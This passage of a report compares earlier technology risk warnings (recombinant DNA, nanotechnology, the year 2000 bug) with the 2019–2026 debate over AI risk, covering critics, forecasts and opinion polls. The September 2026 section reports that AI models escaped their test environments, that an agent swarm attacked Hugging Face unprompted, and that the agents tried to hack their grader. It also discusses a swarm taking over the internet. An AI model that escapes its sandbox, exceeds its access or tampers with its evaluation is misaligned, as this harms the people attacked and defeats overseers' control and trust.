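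The rules changed more slowly than the scientists' opinions, and the NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978. Fredrickson recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the process had by then been so tiresome that someone celebrated the new rules by sending the health secretary a mock Vatican telegram in Latin.

At the same time, in December 1978, the government added 14 members, six of them non-biologists, to the NIH's advisory committee (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Proposed rule changes had to be discussed at an open meeting before the NIH's director decided on them. In January 1980 the NIH relaxed physical containment for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and further revisions followed.

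This caused little backlash, partly because the scientists had said in 1975 that they expected to revise the rules. Unlike Japan's utilities, they had not made promises that a later change would contradict. The warning also placed very little burden on the public, since slowing down work and paying for new laboratories fell mostly to the scientists who had raised the alarm. Useful products soon followed, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

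Trust did suffer for a while. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for most of this period, describes half a decade of "recriminations and anxiety". The later acceptance of laboratory research and medicines did not extend to GM crops in Europe.

### Nanotechnology's grey goo and ordinary dust

Nanotechnology means making and using materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, usually below 100 nanometres, or about a thousandth the width of a hair. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build almost anything atom by atom. He also imagined machines that copied themselves until they had consumed all life on Earth, a scenario known as "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, publicised this danger in *Wired* magazine. Meanwhile, the American government was promoting nanotechnology as the next industrial revolution.

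The self-copying machines were never built, and the disaster did not happen. In 2004 Drexler himself co-wrote a paper arguing that nanoscale factories would not need such machines. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no sign that they were coming, and recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals.

Scientists had good reason to worry about nanoparticles. Making a material's particles a tenth as wide gives the same weight ten times the surface area, and chemical reactions happen at the surface. Very small particles can also reach parts of the body that larger ones cannot. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes caused asbestos-like inflammation in mice. Factories can respond to this finding with filters and masks, whereas nobody could have said what to do about grey goo, the imagined spread of self-replicating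 machines.

Andrew Maynard, who advised on nanotechnology's risks in the 2000s, and a co-author argue in The Conversation that the field "got it right". They recall that its promoters had seen the backlash against GM crops and feared a similar one. Environmental groups disputed claims that the technology was safe, and extremists sent bombs to researchers. Government agencies responded by bringing in critics, companies and people from outside the field. They funded research on health risks and social questions, and a 2003 law committed the United States to wide participation. Maynard believes this work allowed the technology to thrive.

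Maynard did some of that work himself, and his account includes no comparison with a country that neglected it. A rival explanation is that most people never noticed nanotechnology. In American polls from 2006 to 2009, between a third and a half of respondents had heard nothing at all about it. Companies used it in products such as sunscreens and computer chips without drawing attention to it. When about 100 people in Germany fell ill in 2006 after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, the story soon faded. The spray turned out to contain no nanoparticles, but a public already worried about nanotechnology might have blamed it before this was known.

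An experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues (2009) favours this rival explanation. They surveyed about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Participants who received no information had similar views whatever their cultural values, while those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits split along cultural lines. Wider attention might therefore have polarised the public, and engagement with a few thousand people could hardly have prevented that. But Maynard's approach could still have helped by finding hazards before they injured enough people to cause a scandal. The two explanations are compatible, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

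### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. In 2000, a program that calculated ages by subtracting these two-digit years would give someone born in 1960 an age of minus 60. Programmers could store all four digits instead, or tell the program to treat low numbers, such as 00 to 29, as years in the 2000s. Either repair was simple, but large organisations had to find every date in millions of lines of code.

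In the late 1990s, warnings about the year 2000 bug spread from faulty payrolls to failing power stations, because lifts, telephone exchanges and industrial equipment had built-in chips that might contain dates. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, or ten in a million, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

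Americans spent about $100 billion on the year 2000 bug. Estimates of worldwide spending range from $200 billion to $500 billion. On 1 January 2000 almost nothing serious happened. Some American credit card companies billed people twice, health insurance payments were late and a spy satellite system worked poorly for a time. One of the worst known failures came to light only in May, in Sheffield, England, where a computer had miscalculated mothers' ages and given about 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

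### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Many people concluded that the danger had been invented, perhaps to enrich programmers, as The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* recounts. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005) makes a more careful case in *The Y2K scare*. He accepts that the bug was real and that a few vital systems needed repair beforehand, but argues that organisations should have left everything else alone and fixed whatever broke.

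His main evidence comes from countries that did little. Italy's official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe almost ignored the problem. Advisers in Britain told travellers to avoid Italy and Germany around the New Year, yet neither country had serious trouble. Small businesses that had done nothing also reopened normally. More than 70% of American companies surveyed had already had failures related to the bug before the New Year, and the public had noticed virtually none of them.

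Quiggin also thinks that people could have known this by mid-1999. Consultants expected 35% of failures to happen during 1999, because many organisations' financial year 2000 began then. No critical system failed, so he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. That estimate is too confident, because if critical failures happen at random, a year in which three are expected will still pass without any about 5% of the time. Three expected critical failures in 1999 would imply five or six in 2000, when the other 65% of failures were due. Many organisations had also finished some of their repairs by 1999, so a quiet year did not show what would have happened without those repairs.

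Defenders reply that countries which seemed to do nothing had help. The Senate committee suggested that foreign governments did more in the last two months than outsiders realised, that multinational companies repaired systems abroad, and that staff stood by to run equipment by hand. Motorola, for instance, paid for support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running, according to *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*. Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, also said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people overseas were too embarrassed to report their failures.

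Late starters could also do the work more cheaply. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts with United Nations support, reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 but only a few cents by the end. By then, early starters had also found out which equipment did not need checking.

The Center argues that countries' spending differed less than it seemed, but its index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems in each country, ranges from $318 for Sweden to $2 for Bulgaria. Lower prices could explain much of that gap, but hardly all of it. Quiggin asks why Australia did not wait and benefit from American work, as Italy had. Waiting would have been sensible for many Australian businesses, but someone had to do the work first, and the countries most dependent on computers had the most to lose by waiting.

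The repairs probably prevented a great many errors in payrolls, bills and bank records, where two-digit dates were common. There was never much evidence that power and transport would suffer a general collapse, and by late 1999 the chip tests had contradicted that prediction. People who still called such a collapse likely in December 1999 were overselling the risk.

### Why successful prevention looks like a false alarm

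The difficulty of judging prevented harm goes beyond computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks it equally likely that a danger is real and that it is imaginary. If it is real, thorough repairs have a 90% chance of preventing visible trouble. If it is imaginary, there will be no trouble anyway. After a quiet outcome in a country that made the repairs, the probability that the danger was real is

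0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 0.47

In a country that made repairs, a quiet outcome hardly changes the probability that the danger was real, which starts at 0.5. In a country that made no repairs, a real danger might have had only a 10% chance of passing quietly, so a quiet outcome reduces the probability to 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.09. This is why Quiggin relies on Italy. But if foreign companies and last-minute work raised the chance of a real danger passing quietly in Italy to 50%, the probability falls only to 0.33. The argument over Italy is therefore mostly about how much uncounted repair work was done there.

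Quiggin points out that this difficulty rewards excessive warnings. An official who recommended waiting would have been blamed, and perhaps sued, for any failure, while one who recommended checking everything could credit the checks if nothing went wrong. In a later post, *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that after the quiet New Year "everyone claimed victory". Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, but its government published only a 17-page report afterwards, which did not compare costs and benefits. The people who had done the repairs could do little to rebut the charge of a hoax, because nobody had left comparable systems unrepaired and recorded what happened to them.

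### Why these warnings did little damage

The year 2000 bug is still a common example of a false alarm, but nobody seems to have measured whether it made people less willing to accept later advice about computers. One reason to doubt a large effect is that officials corrected their message before the new year. From September 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center predicted few, if any, serious disruptions, and the final forecasts were roughly right.

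Changing the message openly also helped with recombinant DNA. Like American officials dealing with swine flu in 1976, the scientists at Asilomar gave no probabilities, but the scientists had agreed in advance that new evidence should change the rules.

Giving outsiders power over the decision seems to have settled the recombinant DNA dispute in Cambridge, but it was not essential to keeping trust in the other two cases. Nanotechnology's public meetings rarely decided anything, and specialists and managers handled the year 2000 repairs almost entirely by themselves. Visible benefits do not explain all three cases either. Insulin helped people who knew they needed it, whereas the year 2000 repairs prevented failures that the public never saw. Low public attention may have protected nanotechnology, but it cannot explain the year 2000 case because the bug was widely known.

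In all three cases, the precautions required little of ordinary people. Scientists postponed experiments, companies paid programmers, and regulators tested particles. The public was not asked to accept injections, as it was in the influenza campaigns of 1976 and 2009, so nobody could be injured by a precaution that later looked unnecessary. The cases are therefore better evidence that experts can warn early about their own work without losing trust than that the public will forgive a false alarm after making sacrifices for it. They are also poor evidence of how the public reacts when experts' reassurances prove wrong, because no laboratory epidemic or collapse of the power grid occurred.

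## How AI companies, critics and governments have described AI risk

The biologists who met at Asilomar warned about their own research and stopped the riskiest experiments before asking anyone else to act. Many people who build artificial intelligence warn about it in far stronger terms, but their companies keep building it and hope to sell it to everyone. As a result, people argue about the motives behind these warnings as much as about the danger.

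### From GPT-2 to the extinction statement

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text in fluent English. It published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as producing fake news, spam and abuse. It then released larger versions in stages. When it released the full model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

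When OpenAI delayed the release of the full GPT-2 model, it called the delay an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It warned of misuse rather than catastrophe. Some researchers accused it at the time of seeking publicity, and people now often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, although the misuse OpenAI described became common once people had better models.

The language grew stronger in March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many researchers signed an open letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity". They asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear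 war. They gave no probability or date for extinction.

Politicians soon adopted this language. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement that September (Kayser-Bril, 2026, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*). In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed at a summit in England that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

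### "Hand-wringing about safety"

Others thought the fear absurd. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, wrote in June 2023 that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity was "a profound category error", because a machine has no evolved drives. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous". He believed AI was still far from human intelligence and that engineers would learn to make it safe as they developed it.

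The American government described AI risk differently after the 2024 election. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". That October David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening people into supporting rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. According to 404 Media, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported California's AI safety law only after legislators exempted all but the biggest laboratories.

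Andreessen, LeCun and Vance differed in how much of the risk they denied. Andreessen dismissed it in the strict sense, since nobody in 2023 had evidence that could rule it out. LeCun's confidence rested partly on a forecast of slow progress that now looks wrong. Vance treated talk of the danger as an obstacle, but did not deny the danger itself.

Amodei complained of both extremes. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". He added that it had since become fashionable to focus on AI's opportunities, although "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

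### Cures, abundance and jobs

The same companies have also promised large benefits. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", echoing Lewis Strauss's forecast about electricity. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and create "a world of abundance".

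Some statements about AI are both warnings and boasts. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a prediction that is alarming to graduates but may appeal to employers who want to cut costs. Fortune (2026) reports that he has since toned the warning down and now calls AI a multiplier of output, and that Altman has made a similar change, as their companies prepare to sell shares to the public. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell.

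### September 2026

The alarm of September 2026 followed real incidents. PBS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that models had broken out of their test environments and gained access to real computer systems. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. They also tried to hack the software grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small.

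On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a post on X. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was "not a marketing stunt". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure on it, but did not call it fake.

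*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two Anthropic researchers who had not resigned backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads work there on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

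Amodei published his essay four days later. He argued that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models, while continuing to train them. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies then joined his call.

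Amodei also wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. One of the most prominent people warning about AI therefore agreed with critics that an earlier call to stop had come too soon. His own call came just after 28 August, when OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

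Trump responded on 19 September that the government would not "hinder or stifle" the industry and could deal with anything bad through existing criminal and civil law. Lind (2026) approved of this response in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* and claimed that Lina Khan, a former antitrust regulator and a critic of large companies, had reached much the same view. But Khan's position was different. In the post Lind quotes, she said officials should enforce existing laws "alongside" any new efforts. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed, but also would not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

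### Marketing, distraction or lobbying?

Kayser-Bril, who works for the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. Tobacco executives responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives point to a future catastrophe to make discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms look small, and to make themselves seem the only people who can control their creations. He notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in 2023 kept to it, and that European politicians were negotiating an AI law at the time.

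OpenAI's conduct gives this some support. In 2022, a year before Altman signed the extinction statement, the company privately told European officials that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. But the law that the EU adopted in 2024 covers both kinds of danger. It restricts uses of AI in hiring and policing, for example, and puts extra duties on makers of models that could pose "systemic" risks. Any attempt to distract legislators therefore did not stop them from regulating current uses of AI.

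Kayser-Bril also points out that even the nuclear industry always played down catastrophe. This makes the AI companies' behaviour unusual, but it could mean either that they have found a more effective tactic or that they are sincerely worried.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning about AI can be "both alarmist and advertising", whatever the speaker intends. Companies that want trillion-dollar valuations need investors to believe that their product is extraordinarily powerful, and few things sound more powerful than a threat to the species. Yet the more than seventy AI commercials Serazio studied mostly showed a helpful product, with themes of empowerment and efficiency. If warnings of doom help sell AI, they probably do so to investors rather than to the public.

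In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball objects that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists defer to it. When Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's 10% was "not unreasonable", the interviewer replied, "Wow. Oh my god," and did not ask how he had arrived at it. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but 10% when the question was about humans losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way to reach such an outcome, so it should not have received the higher figure. Readers can take such numbers as a sign that experts are worried, but not as measurements of the risk.

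In October the blogger Scott Alexander replied to the cynics. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three accusations, that the companies are hyping their product, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that shut out competitors. He calls all of them clearly false, for three reasons:

- Experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI at the risk of losing $2 million in shares.
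- The leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017 he was already hoping that rival laboratories would cooperate on safety instead of racing.
- As a corporate plot, it would be "incredibly dumb".

Coxon's case fits this account. He told Axios that he quit two months before any of his shares vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

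Alexander's evidence makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to raise money. It is much weaker evidence against Serazio's argument, which depends on the effect of the warnings whether or not anyone planned it, or against the suspicion that a sincere executive will still prefer rules that suit the company. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes a similar complaint, that fear of superintelligence is leading to decisions that leave AI in fewer hands and less open to inspection.

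Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but sees no reason for anyone else to believe it, because nearly all of those working on AI safety belong to the same intellectual movement. That is a fair warning against judging the risk by how many insiders believe in it, since sincere people can share the same mistake. It applies less well to Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had long careers in mainstream computer science before they warned about AI.

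People who dismiss the danger also have interests. Andreessen invests in AI, and LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted much of the online attack on the September warnings, but acknowledges that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings.

Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, said in the group's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that "we can't really trust anything these self-interested billionaires say" but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wanted legislators to listen to independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid entrenching the largest companies.

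Greer's position is more consistent than it may sound. People usually discount statements that serve the speaker's interest, and a company's warning that its own product may kill people does not obviously do so. Some of the evidence also no longer depends on the companies' word, since METR, an independent group that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. But the companies know the most about their unreleased models, so the independent experts Greer prefers still need the companies to give them access.

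### Have the warners cried wolf?

Testing this charge fairly requires predictions of harm that include a date, and there are surprisingly few. The table lists some of the clearest dated claims about AI's harms and its effects on jobs.

| Speaker and year | Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge, mathematician and novelist, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and soon afterwards the end of "the human era" | Failed |
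| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, so stop training them | Failed |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | A substantial risk that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks | No such attack, but the claim was about ability |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years | Open until 2030, with no large effect so far |
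| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | A chance above 10% that AI kills everyone within a decade | Open until 2036 |
| Dario Amodei, 2026 | A more capable swarm could take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | Open until September 2027 |

Critics often cite Hinton's error about radiologists. Two days after Coxon resigned, Bolt (2026) used it against the September warnings in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. The number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, according to *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), published by AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous website that scores public predictions. The error is a good reason to doubt Hinton's forecasts about jobs. It is a weaker reason to doubt his warnings about extinction, for which he has given a wide range of probabilities and has predicted only that AI will surpass humans some time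 between 2028 and 2043.

Most of the other well-known failed predictions are about what AI would be able to do, not the harm it would cause. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), another anonymous site, lists several by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known forecaster of AI catastrophe. In 2001 he guessed that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020. He was hoping to build one at the time, so his guess was as much a promise as a warning.

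Warnings about AI's effect on elections come closer to a false alarm. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's expert panel ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and expected AI to make it worse. After that year's elections, Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about politics and social issues that fact-checkers had identified on its platforms. Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and fact-checkers miss things, but nobody has shown that AI fakes decided a major election that year.

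Some campaigners also proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy group, recommended outside audits and tight security for models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta had already released one trained with about eight times as many, and no disaster followed. People who remember the proposal may mistake this precaution for a prediction of disaster.

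Most of the warnings that came true did not include a date. In 2016 Amodei and several colleagues described how an AI system might cheat by tampering with whatever measures its success. Ten years later OpenAI's agents tried to hack their grader. The researchers had identified a real problem long before it could do any damage, but this does not show that it will lead to catastrophe.

Many of the most serious claims are conditional. Amodei's warning about the internet assumes that models become more capable while staying as badly behaved as the swarm that attacked Hugging Face. If companies fix the behaviour and nothing happens by September 2027, critics may call the warning a false alarm and Amodei may call it a success. People disagreed in the same way after the year 2000 bug. He could reduce the room for such disagreement by saying now what evidence would show that he had overestimated the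 danger.

### Forecasts of capability and forecasts of harm

AI Forecast Ledger counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Amodei's claim that it would soon write 90% of code. The success is Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at at least 16%, and a simple verdict of right or wrong is a poor way to judge a probability.

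Todd (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, using a broader set of forecasts covering 18 months. Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. Todd himself expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow.

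The two records are compatible. The Ledger collects the loudest predictions, many of them from company leaders, who Todd agrees were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen. A leader's prediction that comes true a few months late counts as a failure on the Ledger, while a typical expert's forecast for mathematics was decades too late.

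Todd's findings are bad news for anyone whose calm depended on AI staying weak. They do not show that the warnings of catastrophe are right, because harm requires more than capability. Roughly, the probability of catastrophe is

P(dangerous capability) × P(AI turns against people or people misuse it, given the capability) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

In an invented example, a pessimist puts the last two terms at 20% and 50%, and an optimist puts them at 2% and 10%. Both put the first term, the chance of dangerous capability by 2035, at 40%, so the pessimist's probability of catastrophe is 4% and the optimist's is 0.08%. If faster progress persuades both to raise the first term to 80%, their answers double to 8% and 0.16%, but the pessimist still thinks catastrophe is fifty times as likely as the optimist does. Only evidence about AI's behaviour and about safeguards can bring them closer,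 so the incidents of summer 2026 matter more to this argument than any medal in mathematics.

Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, but its abilities grew much faster than they had predicted.

Katja Grace, who has led several surveys of AI researchers, thinks the idea of crying wolf discourages useful warnings. She argues on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that people should warn of a terrible event while it is still improbable, so the event will not happen after most good warnings. The boy in the fable lied, but people now use the phrase for anyone whose alarm is not followed by disaster. She says this frightens people into waiting to warn until a danger is so obvious that nobody could mock them. She accepts that alarmists should not escape all blame by saying they only called the event possible. She proposes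 keeping detailed records of predictions and scoring them against the probabilities the speakers gave.

Her case is persuasive for warnings that require little action. It is weaker when a warning calls for substantial action, because false alarms then use up money, patience and perhaps people's willingness to respond next time. Scoring predictions also cannot help much with extinction, because nobody would be alive to credit Hubinger if that prediction proved correct, though he can build a record on smaller predictions about AI.

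### Did the warnings turn the public against AI?

In August 2026, before Coxon resigned, the investor Gavin Baker argued that Amodei's warnings had helped turn Americans against AI, and data centres in particular. He wanted Amodei to be a more positive advocate for the AI industry.

Amodei agreed that the public disliked AI but denied that he or any other AI leader was the main cause. "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust," he wrote in a post reproduced by Willison (2026). He said ordinary people suspected companies, governments and the technology industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", for reasons that went back decades. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

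In the terms used for the earlier cases, Amodei was claiming that AI had inherited distrust from other industries and added to it by overselling benefits, while Baker was claiming that the companies had frightened their own customers. Each had a reason to favour his explanation, since Baker invests in technology and Amodei was defending his record. The timing doesn't show which is right, because opposition to data centres was growing by February 2026, after three years of both warnings and undelivered promises. People can also object to a data centre over electricity prices, water or noise without a view on superintelligence.

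Gioino (2026) sides with Baker in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*. She writes that airlines learned to keep danger out of their advertisements because a company that talks about safety makes people think of crashes. She cites Pan Am, which advertised its security in the 1980s before a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988. But Pan Am was reassuring passengers rather than warning them, so its example better shows that a confident promise of safety can fail. Airlines can also say little about crashes because government investigators examine them and publish the causes.

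Amodei's answer has a weakness of its own. In August he wrote that talk of curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive, and that the only remedy was to actually cure cancer. But in September he opened his call for a slowdown by promising again that AI could cure most major diseases within ten years.

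## Which AI safety institutions the public might accept

Amodei and Baker disagreed about why Americans dislike AI companies, but polls from autumn 2026 leave little doubt that most Americans want somebody to restrain the industry. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 US adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

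These answers show demand for rules, but people who want rules may still refuse to accept the decisions of whoever makes them.

### Support for rules and distrust of regulators

Many Americans distrust the institutions that might write or enforce rules for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) describes an October survey of 2,980 people in which 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But 59% did not trust the national government to act in society's interest over data centres, and 71% did not trust big technology companies at all on the subject.

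Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that a similar share of voters, 63%, lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI. That share has hardly changed since 2023, so three years of warnings and dismissals seem to have had little effect on it. Much of the distrust probably predates the debate about AI.

The form of the question affects which regulator looks popular, and an agency that most voters approve of when asked about it alone may be the first choice of far fewer. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead asked people to pick the three regulators they trusted most from a list. Independent experts outside government and the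 industry were chosen most often, by 48%, while 33% chose a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration. AI companies and an international organisation were each chosen by 21%, and 17% of people trusted nobody on the list.

Trust also depends on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that 54% of Republicans trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively in 2025, compared with 36% of Democrats, although Democrats are more supportive of regulation. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that supporters of the governing party were more trusting in most of the 25 countries surveyed. The American pattern might therefore reverse under a Democratic president. Similarly, Democrats trusted the CDC until Kennedy took over the health department.

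Across those 25 countries, a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to do so, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. About as many Americans trusted the EU (43%) as trusted their own country (44%). According to dev.ua, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in that survey. The two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so relying on either ranking would be unwise.

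### Are the parties moving apart?

Most Republicans and most Democrats want more regulation of AI. In late May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that the two parties almost agreed about the speed of AI, but polls that autumn found wider gaps on speed and regulation. One was a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026).

| Source and month of poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
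|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Labow, September | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| International Business Times, October | Government should regulate AI more strictly | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Navigator Research, October | AI needs more regulation | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Millman, October | Government does too little to regulate AI | 86% | 68% | 18 |

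Only the polls in the first two rows used nearly the same question, and different pollsters ran them, so this is weak evidence of a trend. A trend would make sense, though, because Trump told the country between those two polls that the government would not hinder the industry, and Macy and colleagues' experiments suggest that party cues matter most when people have few settled views.

### Choosing between designs

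*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey that made people choose between competing proposals, whereas ordinary polls let them ask for safety, innovation, national control and international cooperation all at once. In December 2025, the researchers showed pairs of invented proposals to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or technology firms, and worked either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features independently, they could measure how much each one affected people's choices.

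Putting safety first had the largest effect. People picked a proposal that favoured safety about 56% of the time and one that favoured innovation about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government over firms and international over national rules, but only by roughly three points each.

Those weaker preferences also varied by country. Respondents in Britain, China, Germany and the United States preferred government authority, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, Americans had no clear preference, and respondents in the other five countries preferred international rules.

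People seem to care more about what the rules are for than about who enforces them. Trust in government did not predict support for regulating AI, which helps explain how Americans can want rules while distrusting the federal government. But the study named no real company, agency or politician in its proposals, so it measured preferences for types of institution, without the effect a real regulator's reputation would have.

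### What warnings do to opinion

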